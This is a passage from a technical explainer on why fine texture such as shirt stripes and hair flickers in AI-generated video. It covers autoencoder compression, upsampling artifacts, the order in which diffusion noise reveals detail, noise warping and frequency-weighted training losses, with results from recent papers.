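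The latent's grid of positions is also too coarse to represent fine detail directly. In *Latent-Frequency Validity*, Xue, Xiong and Quan (2026) convert latent frequencies to pixel frequencies by dividing by the size of the block. The fastest alternation between latent positions, 0.5 cycles per position, corresponds to only 0.0625 cycles per pixel across the frame and 0.125 cycles per frame in time. The shirt's stripes are four times too fine for that grid, so the encoder has to store them in the 16 numbers, or *channels*, at each position.

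Using four autoencoders, Xue and colleagues decoded a latent, filtered chosen frequencies out of the video and encoded the result. They then searched for a filter that would have the same effect when applied directly to the latent. Of 544 combinations of autoencoder and video filter, 423 had a latent filter that passed their validation test, and 146 of those latent filters worked only if they mixed channels. Correcting for the block size was also not enough in most cases. An encoder evidently does more than shrink the video, and one can't expect to remove a particular flicker by turning down the matching frequency in the latent.

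### Grey cloth or guessed stripes

When the latent doesn't specify a detail, the decoder fills it in according to its training. Suppose the latent records that a sleeve has stripes A levels above and below the average brightness, but not which stripes are dark, so that two pictures are equally likely. If the decoder produces one of them, it is right half the time and off by 2A at every pixel the other half, for a mean squared error of 2A². If it makes the sleeve flat grey, it is always off by A, for an error of A². Training on squared error therefore favours the grey sleeve, even though it is visibly missing the stripes.

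*MotionStrata* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on very compact video autoencoders, describes the same problem. A decoder that produces a single fixed output can average over the possible reconstructions and oversmooth. The paper instead uses a small generative model as the decoder, which samples one of those reconstructions.

Most video autoencoders add a *discriminator* during training, a second network that learns to distinguish reconstructions from originals. It can detect a reconstruction in which striped cloth has turned grey, so the decoder learns to produce plausible stripes, even if they increase the squared error. HaCohen and colleagues report that training with squared error alone often blurs the picture at high compression. A *perceptual loss*, which compares features from a trained network, reduces the blur but can add false texture, particularly where there is a lot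 of motion.

Training combines these terms, and the result is a compromise. In the paired tests described earlier, the reconstruction had less detail than the original 98% of the time, so the discriminator doesn't restore all the lost detail. Plausible stripes may be good enough for a still image, but in a video the decoder also has to produce the same stripes in the next frame and move them with the sleeve.

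### How upsampling copies a wave

The decoder also adds patterns unrelated to the scene because it has to turn each latent position into many pixels. The explanation below is derived from how upsampling layers work, not from measurements of any particular decoder.

Take a row of values containing a wave at 0.1 cycles per value, and double the number of values by inserting a zero after each one. The wave now takes twice as many values to complete a cycle, so its frequency falls to 0.05. But the zeros also switch the wave on and off at every second value. If m counts the positions in the longer row, the result is

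½ · [1 + (−1)^m] · cos(2π · 0.05m) = ½ · cos(2π · 0.05m) + ½ · cos(2π · 0.45m)

The second term is a copy of the wave at 0.45 cycles per value, as strong as the original. In general, a wave that ends up at frequency g has a copy at 0.5 − g.

Filtering after inserting the zeros weakens the copy. The simplest filter replaces each zero with the value before it, which leaves the copy with tan²(πg) times the power of the wave, or about 2.5% for the wave at 0.05. Interpolating between neighbours squares that factor, which makes the copy negligible. Both methods weaken the copy less when the detail is finer. The next table gives the result for a wave at 0.4 cycles per value, which moves to 0.2 and has its copy at 0.3.

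| Method of doubling | Power left in the wave at 0.2 | Power of its copy at 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insert zeros and scale to full brightness | 100% | 100% |
| Repeat each value | 65% | 35% |
| Interpolate between neighbours | 43% | 12% |

Inserting zeros doubles the energy, while interpolation loses almost half of it. This is consistent with the experiment by Durall and colleagues, in which one choice of layer produced too much high-frequency energy and another too little. The filters that a decoder learns can improve on all three methods, but a filter only a few values wide can't cleanly separate waves at 0.2 and 0.3.

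These copies depend on the scene, so they fall at different frequencies in different clips and would blur together in an averaged spectrum. A fixed peak comes from a pattern that appears whatever the video shows, and uneven filter weights can produce one. After zero insertion, a filter computes the even positions from one set of its weights and the odd positions from another. If one set adds up to 1.02 and the other to 0.98, a flat wall with a brightness of 100 comes out as 102, 98, 102, 98. This alternation is a wave at 0.5 cycles per value, and it is the copy of the average brightness, which has a frequency of 0.

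A decoder that enlarges each side of the frame eightfold typically does so in three doublings, and each doubling stretches the patterns left by earlier ones. A wave at 0.5 cycles per pixel from the first doubling moves to 0.25 in the second. The third moves it to 0.125 and adds a copy at 0.375. Fixed patterns can therefore appear at every multiple of 0.125 cycles per pixel. Unevenness both across and down the frame produces a checkerboard, whose peak lies on the diagonal of the frequency map. Corvi and colleagues found the peaks there most useful to a detector.

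The derivation shows where peaks can appear but not how high they will be. Nonlinear steps between the decoder's layers can also create further frequencies. A layer that repeats values and then applies one shared filter leaves a flat wall flat, so not every upsampling layer produces the fixed pattern.

### The same pattern in time

The same effect can occur across frames. A decoder that turns one latent frame into four video frames can do it by doubling twice. If uneven weights make every second frame slightly brighter after the first doubling, so that brightness alternates between 102 and 98, the second doubling stretches the pattern to 102, 102, 98, 98. This pattern repeats every four frames, at 0.25 cycles per frame, or six times a second at 24 frames per second. Eightfold upsampling can leave a pattern that repeats every eight frames, or three times a second at the same frame rate.

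The unevenness may affect the strength of fine detail more than overall brightness. If so, the weave of a sleeve would sharpen and soften in the same rhythm, like the flickering stripes described earlier.

This agrees with the four-frame and eight-frame rhythms in the *VAE Rhythm* survey and with the temporal peaks that Corvi and colleagues found. The agreement is good evidence that the autoencoder's grouping of frames causes the rhythm, but weaker evidence that uneven upsampling does. Another possible cause is that some frames in a group are harder to reconstruct than others. *Conditional Residual Prediction* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that *causal* convolutions, in which each frame draws only on itself and earlier frames, give frames unequal access to information and uneven quality. Uneven quality within a group of four would also repeat every four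 frames. Changing only the upsampling layer and retraining the decoder could separate the two explanations.

### Decoders that treat frames separately

The most obvious flicker came from early latent video generators, which borrowed their autoencoder from an image generator and decoded each frame on its own. Such a decoder gives the same output for the same input, so a still, noise-free shot would not flicker. But if a sleeve moves three pixels, the grid of 8-by-8 blocks divides the fabric's weave in different places, which changes the latent and the texture that the decoder supplies. Sensor noise can have the same effect, and in a generated video each frame's latent also has its own small errors.

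In *Align your Latents*, Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2023) found that encoding and decoding a coherent video was enough to cause this flicker. They kept the encoder unchanged, added decoder layers that link neighbouring frames, and trained those layers on video with a discriminator that took several frames at once as input.

They measured the effect on driving videos with two scores. The *Fréchet video distance* (FVD) compares the statistics of features from two sets of clips, and the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID) does the same for single frames. Lower is better for both. Tuning the decoder on video cut the FVD of reconstructed clips from 390.88 to 32.94, while the FID rose from 7.61 to 9.17. Motion in the clips became far more realistic, though single frames became slightly less realistic. The same paper reports a similar result for a separate network that enlarges the finished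 frames. Enlarging them jointly instead of one by one cut the FVD from 165.98 to 45.39 and barely changed the FID.

Neither score measures flicker directly, but the frames looked fine individually, so the contrast between the scores suggests it. Geyer, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2023) measured it more directly in *TokenFlow*. They passed real videos through an image autoencoder without editing them, shifted the frames along the original motion, and found a remaining error of 0.002. They attribute this error to invented high-frequency detail, though some of it probably comes from the motion compensation itself. They call the flicker minor and note that existing software can remove it afterwards.

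*Latent-Compressed Variational Autoencoder for Video Diffusion Models* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer comparison that shows the same tendency. On one set of real clips, Stable Diffusion's image autoencoder had an FVD of 284.90 and Stable Video Diffusion's had 188.74, although both store four numbers per block in every frame.

Current video autoencoders decode frames jointly, which has mostly eliminated this problem. It can return when developers trade quality for speed. *Flash-VAED* (2026), which offers faster replacement decoders for Wan 2.1 and LTX-Video, warns that they may cause flicker or lose fine detail in demanding cases.

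### Fast, detailed motion at 1 to 192

Joint decoding doesn't restore detail missing from the latent, and LTX-Video has the most compressed latent in the table above. HaCohen and colleagues found that its autoencoder had most trouble with frames that combine fast motion with intricate detail, which it failed to reconstruct consistently when trained with the usual mixture of losses. In their example, the fault is visible in a single frame, but they say that inconsistencies more often show only when the video plays, meaning that detail changes without cause.

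They train the autoencoder with a discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction together and has to identify which is which. An ordinary discriminator receives one picture at a time, so it can't easily distinguish a soft patch caused by poor reconstruction from a background that the camera left out of focus. They also penalize errors in wavelet bands over space and time, because ordinary pixel losses do too little to preserve high frequencies. Finally, they inject noise into several layers of the decoder so that it can produce more varied fine detail, although the noise contains no information about where the real threads were.

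A further problem affects only generated video, because the decoder learns on latents from real footage, while a diffusion model's latents always contain some error. HaCohen and colleagues report that the resulting artifacts are worse at high compression, especially in regions of fine detail. Liu and colleagues report that the noise Wan 2.1's autoencoder adds to latents in training has a variance of only about 10⁻⁷, while a diffusion model's errors are typically around 0.1.

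LTX-Video's answer is to let the decoder do the last step of the denoising. If z is a clean latent and ε is random noise, the decoder trains on mixtures

z′ = (1 − t) · z + t · ε

with t between 0 and 0.2, and learns to go from z′ straight to clean pixels. It can therefore correct a slightly wrong latent while adding detail that the latent could not hold. In an internal study, viewers strongly preferred videos decoded from t = 0.05 to videos decoded from t = 0, most clearly where there was a lot of motion. HaCohen and colleagues give no percentage, and overall preference says little about whether the texture itself was steadier.

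Other generators use more computation to address the same problem. According to HaCohen and colleagues, Sora and MovieGen use a second diffusion model to add detail at high resolution. *FSVideo* (2026), which also works in a highly compressed latent, enlarges the latent with a small network and runs a second diffusion model on it before decoding.

### What time compression costs in Wan2.1

Wan2.1's autoencoder allows a cleaner comparison because the same trained network can run in two modes. In video mode, it stores the first frame alone, then each group of four frames as one latent frame. In image mode, it handles every frame separately. Zheng, Liu and colleagues passed 1,000 real 81-frame clips, at 336 by 192 pixels, through both modes.

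They scored the results by *peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR), which for brightness between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error)

Video mode reached 27.93 decibels (dB) and image mode 29.04. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, these correspond to typical errors of about 10 and 9 brightness levels. Image mode keeps four times as many numbers, so its compression is only 1 to 12, but its squared error is a little over a fifth lower. This suggests that most of what video mode discards is repetition.

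PSNR scores each frame separately, so an error that stays put counts the same as one that changes in every frame, and the test can't show which mode flickers more. PSNR also gives fine detail no special weight. Video mode compresses the first frame at a ratio of 1:12 and the rest at 1:48, so a video could lose some of its texture just after it starts.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues also disturbed a single latent frame with strong random noise and decoded the clip again. In image mode, only the matching video frame changed, but in video mode the disturbance lasted to the end of a five-second clip. The later frames shown in their example still differed from the undisturbed version by 0.05 to 0.29 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The noise had a standard deviation of 3, far more than the errors of around 0.1 that Liu and colleagues describe, so the test shows that errors can spread, but not that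 they normally spread this far.

Because of this carrying-over, a flaw in an early latent may spoil the cloth for the rest of the clip. But later frames that draw on the same earlier numbers may be more likely to repeat the same invented threads, which would keep the texture steadier than separate decoding could.

The flaws mattered most in a generator that builds a video piece by piece from its own earlier output. When this generator relied on its own frames instead of real ones, its quality fell by 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching it to image mode reduced that loss to 0.039 and, in the paper's example, removed dark patches and speckles from later frames. The total score on VBench rose only from 77.09 to 77.48.

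### Latents that keep detail and latents that are easy to generate

If 16 numbers are too few, storing more helps the decoder but can make the diffusion model's task harder. Guan and colleagues trained an existing autoencoder, WF-VAE, with 4, 8 and 16 channels, then trained the same small diffusion model on each kind of latent.

| Channels | Compression | PSNR of reconstructions (higher is better) | FVD of generated action clips (lower is better) | FVD of generated sky clips (lower is better) |
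| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 to 192 | 30.68 | 565.80 | 198.87 |
| 8 | 1 to 96 | 31.96 | 687.60 | 213.23 |
| 16 | 1 to 48 | 34.62 | 721.43 | 195.94 |

The reconstructions improved steadily, while the generated clips of people performing actions got worse. Time-lapse clips of the sky showed no such trend. Guan and colleagues suggest this is because the sky clips are mostly static and contain little high-frequency content.

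They blame high frequencies in the latent, meaning abrupt changes from one latent position to the next. Fine texture in the picture is different and is stored mainly in the latent's channels, but abrupt changes do occur where texture varies from block to block, such as at the edge of someone's hair. Earlier work found that these high frequencies grow as channels are added. They are also relatively weak, and diffusion models have the most trouble with weak components because of how denoising works.

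Guan and colleagues therefore split the latent into eight wavelet bands and discarded the four that are high in at least two of the three directions (time, height and width). Removing these bands from an already trained 16-channel autoencoder cut its PSNR from 34.62 to 30.49, so they contained information the decoder needed. An autoencoder trained without them from the start reached 33.78 with the same amount of storage, because its encoder learned to put the information in the remaining bands and its decoder learned to fill in more of the detail. On action clips, generation improved at the two smaller sizes and became slightly worse at the largest.

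Liu and colleagues left the bands in place and made the latent smoother. During training, they penalized the encoder whenever the average correlation R between nearby latent positions fell below 0.75:

penalty = max(0, 0.75 − R)

If two neighbours have equal variance and correlation ρ, the high Haar band gets a share (1 − ρ)/2 of their energy. In a 64-channel autoencoder, the penalty raised the measured correlation from 0.49 to 0.80, which for such a pair would cut the high band's share from about 26% to 10%. The generated videos' score from a model trained to predict human preferences rose from 34.0 to 35.5, but their FVD worsened from 553 to 606.

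Smoothing caused no measurable loss of detail. In a 48-channel autoencoder, it raised PSNR slightly, from 38.07 to 38.29. When Liu and colleagues also hid random parts of the latent during training, which makes the decoder more tolerant of errors, PSNR fell to 37.84. With both changes, a diffusion model reached the same preference score about three times as fast as without them.

Their comparison of existing autoencoders shows that the two goals are only loosely connected. They trained the same kind of diffusion model on each autoencoder's latents and scored 17-frame videos at 512 by 512 pixels.

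| Autoencoder | PSNR of reconstructions | Preference score of generated videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HunyuanVideo | 40.31 | 36.9 |
| IV-VAE | 40.29 | 41.8 |
| Wan 2.2 | 39.30 | 42.8 |
| Liu and colleagues' own | 37.84 | 45.9 |

In this comparison, the autoencoder with the best reconstructions gave the worst videos, and the one with the worst reconstructions gave the best. But IV-VAE reconstructs almost exactly as well as HunyuanVideo and scored five points higher, so preserving detail doesn't necessarily make generation hard. The autoencoders also differ in block size and number of channels. The preference score rates the whole video, so a developer who optimizes for it could end up with a decoder that invents more of the detail in hair and cloth if viewers like the result.

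MotionStrata suggests that how the latent values are divided over time also matters. It stores broad movement at half the frame rate and keeps separate values for the fine detail of every frame, on the grounds that pooling several frames can blur or drop detail that changes between them. With the same number of values for motion, this arrangement reached a PSNR of 28.86, compared with 27.58 when movement and detail used the same time grid and 25.79 for a single undivided latent. The clips were only 256 by 256 pixels, so few can have tested how well individual strands of hair are reconstructed.

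## Why denoising leaves fine detail to chance

The decoder works from the latent that the diffusion model supplies, and the diffusion model also has difficulty with fine detail. Fine detail is made of weak waves, which noise hides before strong ones. It therefore takes shape only near the end of denoising, and the threads or strands that appear depend largely on random numbers.

### What noise hides first

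A diffusion model learns by cleaning up corrupted examples. In training, each clean picture x₀ is mixed with random noise ε:

x_t = α · x₀ + σ · ε

The noise is independent at every position and has a variance of 1. As the noise level t goes from 0 to 1, α falls and σ rises until almost nothing of the picture remains. The network receives x_t and learns to estimate either x₀ or the noise, which can be used to calculate x₀. To generate something new, it starts from pure noise and works back to t = 0. Video generators usually do this with latents, but the effect is easier to see with pixels.

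The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so one can compare the picture with the noise at each frequency separately. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, use the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR(f) = α² · C(f) / σ²

where C(f) is the average power of clean pictures at spatial frequency f, on a scale where the noise has a power of 1 at every frequency. Under the 1/f² law, a wave at ten times the frequency has a hundredth of the power. Power is the square of amplitude, so noise with a tenth of the amplitude is enough to bury it.

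The next table uses α = 1 − t and σ = t, as in the image generator Stable Diffusion 3, and assumes that C is 1 at 0.05 cycles per pixel. A wave and the noise then have equal power when t/(1 − t) = √C.

| Spatial frequency (cycles per pixel) | C | Noise level t at which wave and noise are equal | Steps left, out of 48 even ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 100 | 0.91 | about 44 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 | 24 |
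| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | about 4 |

Shading on a man's shirt emerges almost at once during denoising, while stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel rise above the noise only in the last sixth. A generator that took six even steps would have one step left for the stripes. Developers can space the steps unevenly, and Falck and colleagues mention two methods that choose the spacing automatically. Both spend more time on fine detail than common schedules do.

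*Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin, 2022) presents a generator that works explicitly from coarse to fine by reversing a blur. It also uses the power spectra of natural images to show that ordinary diffusion models do something similar implicitly. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) extends this idea by describing each diffusion step as roughly predicting the next higher frequencies from the lower ones already present.

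The order holds only on average. Dieleman points out that a single picture's spectrum isn't a smooth line, and that neither picture nor noise clearly dominates over a wide range of frequencies. The slope also varies. In a set of photographs that included many man-made objects, he measured power falling as 1/f^2.45, so a wave at ten times the frequency would have about 280 times less power, instead of 100 times less.

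Latents follow the same pattern, though less directly. *FreeInit* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2023) measured the signal-to-noise ratio in a video clip's latent and found that noise destroyed low frequencies in space and time much more slowly than high ones. A latent's spectrum is probably flatter than a picture's, because neighbouring latent positions tend to resemble each other less than neighbouring pixels do. In a flatter spectrum, the frequencies emerge closer together in time during denoising. The latent holds the shirt's stripes in its channels, so how late they emerge depends on how strongly the autoencoder encodes them.

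### Whether coarse detail has to come first

Falck and colleagues tested whether this order is necessary by changing the noise. In their alternative, EqualSNR, the noise at each frequency is proportional to the picture's power at that frequency, so all frequencies fade at the same rate and return together.

They expected this to help because the original diffusion method relies on an approximation. Each generation step draws a slightly cleaner picture from a bell curve, which is accurate only if the step removes little noise compared with the signal. Suppose a value in the stripes is always close to either −1 or 1, and one step adds noise with a variance of 4. Whatever the noisy result, the value before the noise was added was near −1 or 1, but a single bell curve wide enough to cover both also produces many values in between, which never occur in the real shirt.

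On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures, Falck and colleagues compared the true distribution for one denoising step with a bell curve. The mismatch was about 60 times as large for a high frequency as for a low one. With EqualSNR, the mismatches at the two frequencies were nearly the same. For their main tests, they generated pictures with a deterministic sampler, which doesn't draw from a bell curve, but they argue that a similar problem affects it.

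A simple classifier was trained to separate real from generated pictures using two numbers that summarize the finest frequencies. It reached 62–65% accuracy when the generator used standard noise, but only about 52% when it used EqualSNR. Guessing would give 50%. In another test, each training picture contained 46 to 50 white dots on a black background. The standard model drew too many dots on average, while the EqualSNR model drew the right number.

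The results for overall quality were less clear. Falck and colleagues matched the average signal-to-noise ratio of the two methods at every step, once by adapting EqualSNR to the standard schedule and once the other way round. The FID scores below (lower is better) are for pictures of churches at 128 by 128 pixels, the highest resolution they tested.

| Schedule | Steps | Standard noise | EqualSNR |
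| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 50 | 29.36 | 19.42 |
| Standard | 1,000 | 23.22 | 19.80 |
| EqualSNR's | 50 | 40.31 | 27.13 |
| EqualSNR's | 1,000 | 20.09 | 24.05 |

EqualSNR was clearly better with 50 steps. With 1,000 steps, which method did better depended on the schedule. These results fit the idea that standard noise leaves too few steps for fine detail, although the smaller pictures of faces didn't show this pattern.

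Working from coarse to fine is therefore not essential, at least for small pictures. The reverse order may not work, since a version that generated fine detail first failed in numerous experiments. Falck and colleagues did not test video or anything larger than 128 by 128 pixels. EqualSNR also changes the training loss by dividing the squared error at each frequency by C(f), so errors of the same size relative to a wave's power count equally in weak and strong waves. The better fine detail could come from the new noise, the new loss or both.

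### Why training neglects weak waves

The loss matters because ordinary squared error gives weak waves little weight. If the network's output leaves out a wave completely, the error grows only by that wave's power. In the table of noise levels above, leaving out the stripes at 0.25 cycles per pixel adds 0.04 to the error, while leaving out a fold at 0.05 cycles per pixel adds 1.

Networks also tend to learn smooth, high-energy components before fine, low-energy ones, which is called *spectral bias*. Falck and colleagues, citing Rahaman and colleagues (2019), give this as a possible alternative explanation for poor fine detail, but note that the evidence comes from networks under strict constraints.

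A model with a single adjustable number shows why learning time should depend on a wave's power. Suppose the model estimates a clean wave of power C by multiplying the noisy wave by a, where the noise has power n relative to the picture. Its expected squared error is

E(a) = (1 − a)² · C + a² · n

The error is lowest at a = C/(C + n). *Gradient descent*, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts a to reduce the error, closing the gap between a and this value at a rate proportional to C + n. The model needs to learn the wave mainly at noise levels where the wave is visible, meaning n is no larger than C. There, C + n is between C and 2C, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/C. Under the 1/f² law, a wave ten times as fine takes about a hundred times as long to learn. If training starts from a = 0 and stops too soon, the wave comes out too faint.

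Real networks don't learn each wave separately, and common training methods adjust the size of their steps, so the gap may be much smaller. The gap also depends on what the network predicts. Many recent video generators predict the *velocity*, which is ε − x₀ when α = 1 − t and σ = t. The squared error of the velocity equals that of x₀ divided by t², which gives more weight to low noise levels. At t = 0.17, where the stripes emerge, ignoring them adds about 36 × 0.04 = 1.44 to the loss. Ignoring the fold at t = 0.5 adds 4 × 1 = 4. That is nearly three times as much as the stripes, compared with 25 times as much when the loss is the squared error of x₀.

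Developers can therefore shift the balance between frequencies by changing how much each noise level counts in training. Dieleman sees this as a strength because the eye is much more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. He believes the ability to weight them accordingly largely explains why diffusion works so well for images.

### Texture follows the noise

Even a perfectly trained model can generate many different textures for the same coarse shape. A sleeve, for example, could have many arrangements of threads, and the prompt rarely specifies one. If the sampler is deterministic, the starting noise determines which one appears.

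A diffusion model needs fine variation in its starting noise to generate fine detail. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* ran diffusion models backwards on blurry microscope images and sketches to find the noise behind them, then generated detailed pictures from that noise. The recovered noise had too little high-frequency content, and the pictures came out too smooth. Methods that added fresh randomness improved the fine detail in 94% of comparisons, but improved the match with the original's coarse structure in only 38%.

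In a video, the choice of fine detail also has to stay the same from frame to frame. *Harnessing Image Diffusion Prior for Photo-Realistic Video Restoration* (Yu, An and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a system that restores damaged video with an image generator, FLUX. The system adds noise to the latent of each damaged frame. The restored video lacked fine detail without this noise, but adding it made the video less stable, and nearly identical neighbouring frames could receive visibly different textures.

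One experiment compared three kinds of noise on a test clip made by repeatedly shifting one picture by eight pixels. Independent noise in each frame made the detail change abruptly. Using the same noise in every frame produced patterns that stayed in place as the picture moved. Noise that moved with the picture gave coherent detail.

The two failures of coherence described earlier therefore both appear here: the weave is redrawn in every frame with independent noise and sticks to the screen with fixed noise. The example is simpler than video generation, though, because FLUX restored each frame individually, while a video generator can coordinate its frames through attention and partly make up for independent noise. The shift of eight pixels also makes the example easier, because it is exactly one position in a latent with blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so the noise can be shifted without interpolation.

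### Moving the noise with the scene

For real footage, Yu and colleagues estimate the motion between damaged frames and shift the noise to follow it. This follows earlier work by Chang and colleagues and by Burgert and colleagues on generated video. *Go-with-the-Flow* (2025), by Burgert and colleagues, uses warped noise to control motion. Yu and colleagues also remove much of the noise's low-frequency part, because the damaged video already contains the coarse structure, which random low-frequency changes only distort.

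They tested both changes on 25 clips. The *warping error* measures what differs between frames after motion compensation.

| Noise added to the latents | Warping error (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent in each frame | 10.061 | 23.90 |
| Moved with the scene | 7.648 | 23.89 |
| Independent, with low frequencies reduced | 7.048 | 25.80 |
| Moved, with low frequencies reduced | 5.670 | 25.81 |

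Moving the noise cut the error by about a fifth to a quarter. It barely changed PSNR or a separate image quality score, so the video didn't become steadier simply by losing detail. Reducing the low frequencies helped slightly more, which suggests that much of the original instability was in coarser structure rather than fine texture. Layers that relate the frames to one another, together with an encoder trained to give steadier latents, cut the error by a further 33%.

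A video can also have a low warping error because it has little detail left to flicker. Competing methods scored as low as 2.472 on these clips, compared with 3.812 for the full system, but Yu and colleagues found that low-scoring methods often oversmoothed the picture. In a study with 100 participants, viewers rated several methods that produced more detail higher, despite their larger warping errors.

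Moving noise correctly is harder than moving a picture. Interpolating halfway between two independent noise values halves the variance and, as with pixels, weakens the finest waves most. Scaling the result up restores the total variance, but the finest waves stay too weak, so repeated interpolation could produce the smooth output that *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* found. Instead of using ordinary interpolation, Yu and colleagues transfer noise between corresponding positions and correct the variance where several values land in one place. They fill uncovered areas with noise from the previous frame, which they locate by estimating the motion backwards, or with new noise if that fails.

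Motion estimation adds computation, and the method needs the motion in advance. The motion can be estimated from a damaged video, but when the input is only a text prompt, a user or another system has to provide it. The latent also limits how precisely noise can follow a surface. If one latent frame represents four video frames, one set of noise values covers all four, so moving the noise can't correct flicker that the decoder adds within that group.

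### FreeInit and the coarse part of the noise

FreeInit, an earlier method, tried to improve coherence by changing the low frequencies of the starting noise. It addressed a flaw in the noise schedule that several video generators had inherited from Stable Diffusion. Even at the highest noise level in training, the lowest frequencies of the latent still contained more signal than noise. The networks therefore always had a faint outline of the video in training, consistent across frames, but received pure noise at generation time.

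Wu and colleagues supplied the missing coarse structure by generating the video several times. After the first pass, they added the original noise back to the finished latent, which left a trace of that structure. They used a gradual filter, with a cutoff of 0.25 on a normalized scale, to keep the low frequencies of the noisy latent, and replaced the high frequencies with new random noise. The next pass started from this mixture.

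Features from DINO, an image network, were used to compare the first frame of each video with the later ones, and VBench's *dynamic degree* measured the amount of movement. Real clips from the same dataset had a dynamic degree of 76.83.

| Generator | Similarity to first frame, before → after | Dynamic degree, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AnimateDiff | 85.24 → 92.01 | 97.03 → 75.30 |
| ModelScope | 88.16 → 91.11 | 80.54 → 68.61 |
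| VideoCrafter | 85.62 → 89.27 | 92.62 → 83.27 |

Part of the higher similarity may come from reduced movement, since a still video resembles its first frame. The amount of movement became more realistic for AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, but ModelScope's videos went from moving more than real video to moving less, by a wider margin. A correction for unstable video can therefore make it too coherent. FVD improved for all three generators, so the benefit didn't come only from reduced movement.

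The results in the table used four extra passes, which is five times the usual amount of sampling. Most of the gain came from the first extra pass, and two passes gave better consistency than a single pass with five times as many steps.

FreeInit does little to keep a shirt's weave steady, because it redraws the high-frequency noise at random before each pass. Wu and colleagues found that replacing as much as 80% of the high frequencies hardly changed the overall video. This shows that the low frequencies determine the layout, but it doesn't show what happens to the fine texture. Generators with α = 1 − t and σ = t also don't have the flaw FreeInit was designed to fix, because α is exactly zero at the highest noise level and no outline of the video remains.

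### Losses that weight frequencies

Two methods from 2026 instead change what training penalizes. Liang, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *GPD*, trained a faster version of Wan2.1 that needs 6 steps instead of 48. They were concerned that larger steps would smooth away detail and motion, so they added a penalty for high-frequency differences between the fast model's latent and a target refined by the original model. The penalty uses the filter

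H = 1 − exp(−a · (f_t²/s_t² + f_h²/s_s² + f_w²/s_s²))

where f_t, f_h and f_w are the latent's frequencies in time, height and width, s_t and s_s are cutoffs of 0.25, and a sets how sharply the filter rises. It applies only in the last stage of training and the less noisy half of the process, because earlier on the high frequencies are mostly noise.

| Penalty | Dynamic degree | Image quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
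| None | 54.17 | 68.96 |
| Same weight at every noise level | 55.56 | 69.04 |
| Only in the less noisy half | 56.94 | 69.07 |

The improvements are small. Dynamic degree is the percentage of clips with substantial movement, and the three values match 39, 40 and 41 clips out of 72. If the test used 72 clips, the penalty changed the result for two of them. Neither score measures whether texture stays the same from frame to frame.

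The filter also reaches well below the frequencies of cloth and hair. If its cutoff is in cycles per latent position, it equals about 0.03 cycles per pixel in Wan2.1, or waves 32 pixels long. The fast model scored 84.04 on VBench and the original 83.92, so using one eighth as many steps had little effect on general quality. But VBench has no test specifically for fine texture, where the theory predicts the most damage.

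In *FADRA*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt Wan2.1 to restore damaged videos of faces, where eyes, teeth and hair often flicker. They divide each frame's latent into blocks of 8 by 8 positions, apply a discrete cosine transform, and weight the squared error in each coefficient by the inverse of the rounding step that JPEG uses for it. They say that this directs more of the model's capacity to fine facial structures. But JPEG generally uses larger steps for finer detail, so the inverse gives high frequencies less weight than low ones.

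The loss still improved several scores on the 50 test videos. Applying it to the latent improved FVD from 64.34 to 58.32 and PSNR from 27.52 to 28.56, but applying it to the velocity worsened FVD to 72.86. In a version of the system with an extra refinement network, the loss improved FVD only from 40.69 to 38.97 and made the faces slightly less faithful to the people's identities.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the frequency weights. By Parseval's theorem, the same loss with equal weights would be ordinary squared error on the latent, and Jiang and colleagues don't report results for that version. The gain may come from penalizing errors in the latent as well as in the velocity, whatever their frequency.

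## Matching fine detail from frame to frame

Even with a perfect decoder and starting noise that follows the scene, a generator still has to put every stripe of the shirt in the right place in every frame, and fine detail leaves the least room for error.

### The cost of a quarter of a pixel

Take a wave at spatial frequency f and subtract a copy displaced by d pixels. The mean square of the difference is

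mean of [cos(2πfx) − cos(2πf(x − d))]² = ½ + ½ − cos(2πfd)

The two halves are the mean squares of the two waves, and the cosine comes from their overlap. Dividing by the wave's own mean square, ½, gives the relative error energy:

E = 2 · (1 − cos(2πfd))

This equals 4 sin²(πfd), the same expression that gave the effect of a wrong motion estimate earlier, although the mistake is now in the video itself rather than in the measurement. Leaving the wave out would give an error of 1, so the last column shows how far a wave can be out of place before omitting it would give a smaller error.

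| Spatial frequency (cycles per pixel) | Error if misplaced by 0.25 pixels | Error if misplaced by 1 pixel | Displacement at which the error reaches 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 4.2 pixels |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 1.7 pixels |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.67 pixels |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 3.6 | 0.42 pixels |

For small displacements, E is close to (2πfd)², so a wave ten times as fine has about a hundred times the relative error. Under the 1/f² law it also has a hundredth of the power, so the two effects cancel and every wave contributes the same absolute error. But the finest octave contains the most waves, so it holds most of the error energy. A slight tremble of the whole picture therefore looks a lot like sensor noise in a spectrum.

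A displacement that changes at random makes the stripes shimmer. If the stripes slip by a further quarter of a pixel in every frame, they move smoothly but at slightly the wrong speed, so they slide across the sleeve. Their energy then lies on a different plane from that of the shirt's folds.

### How attention links the frames

Video generators coordinate their frames mainly through *attention*. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UltraViCo*, set out the calculation for current transformers. The network divides the video into small blocks called *tokens* and computes three lists of numbers from each: a query q, a key k and a value v. Token i then draws on token j with the weight

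P(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √D) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √D)

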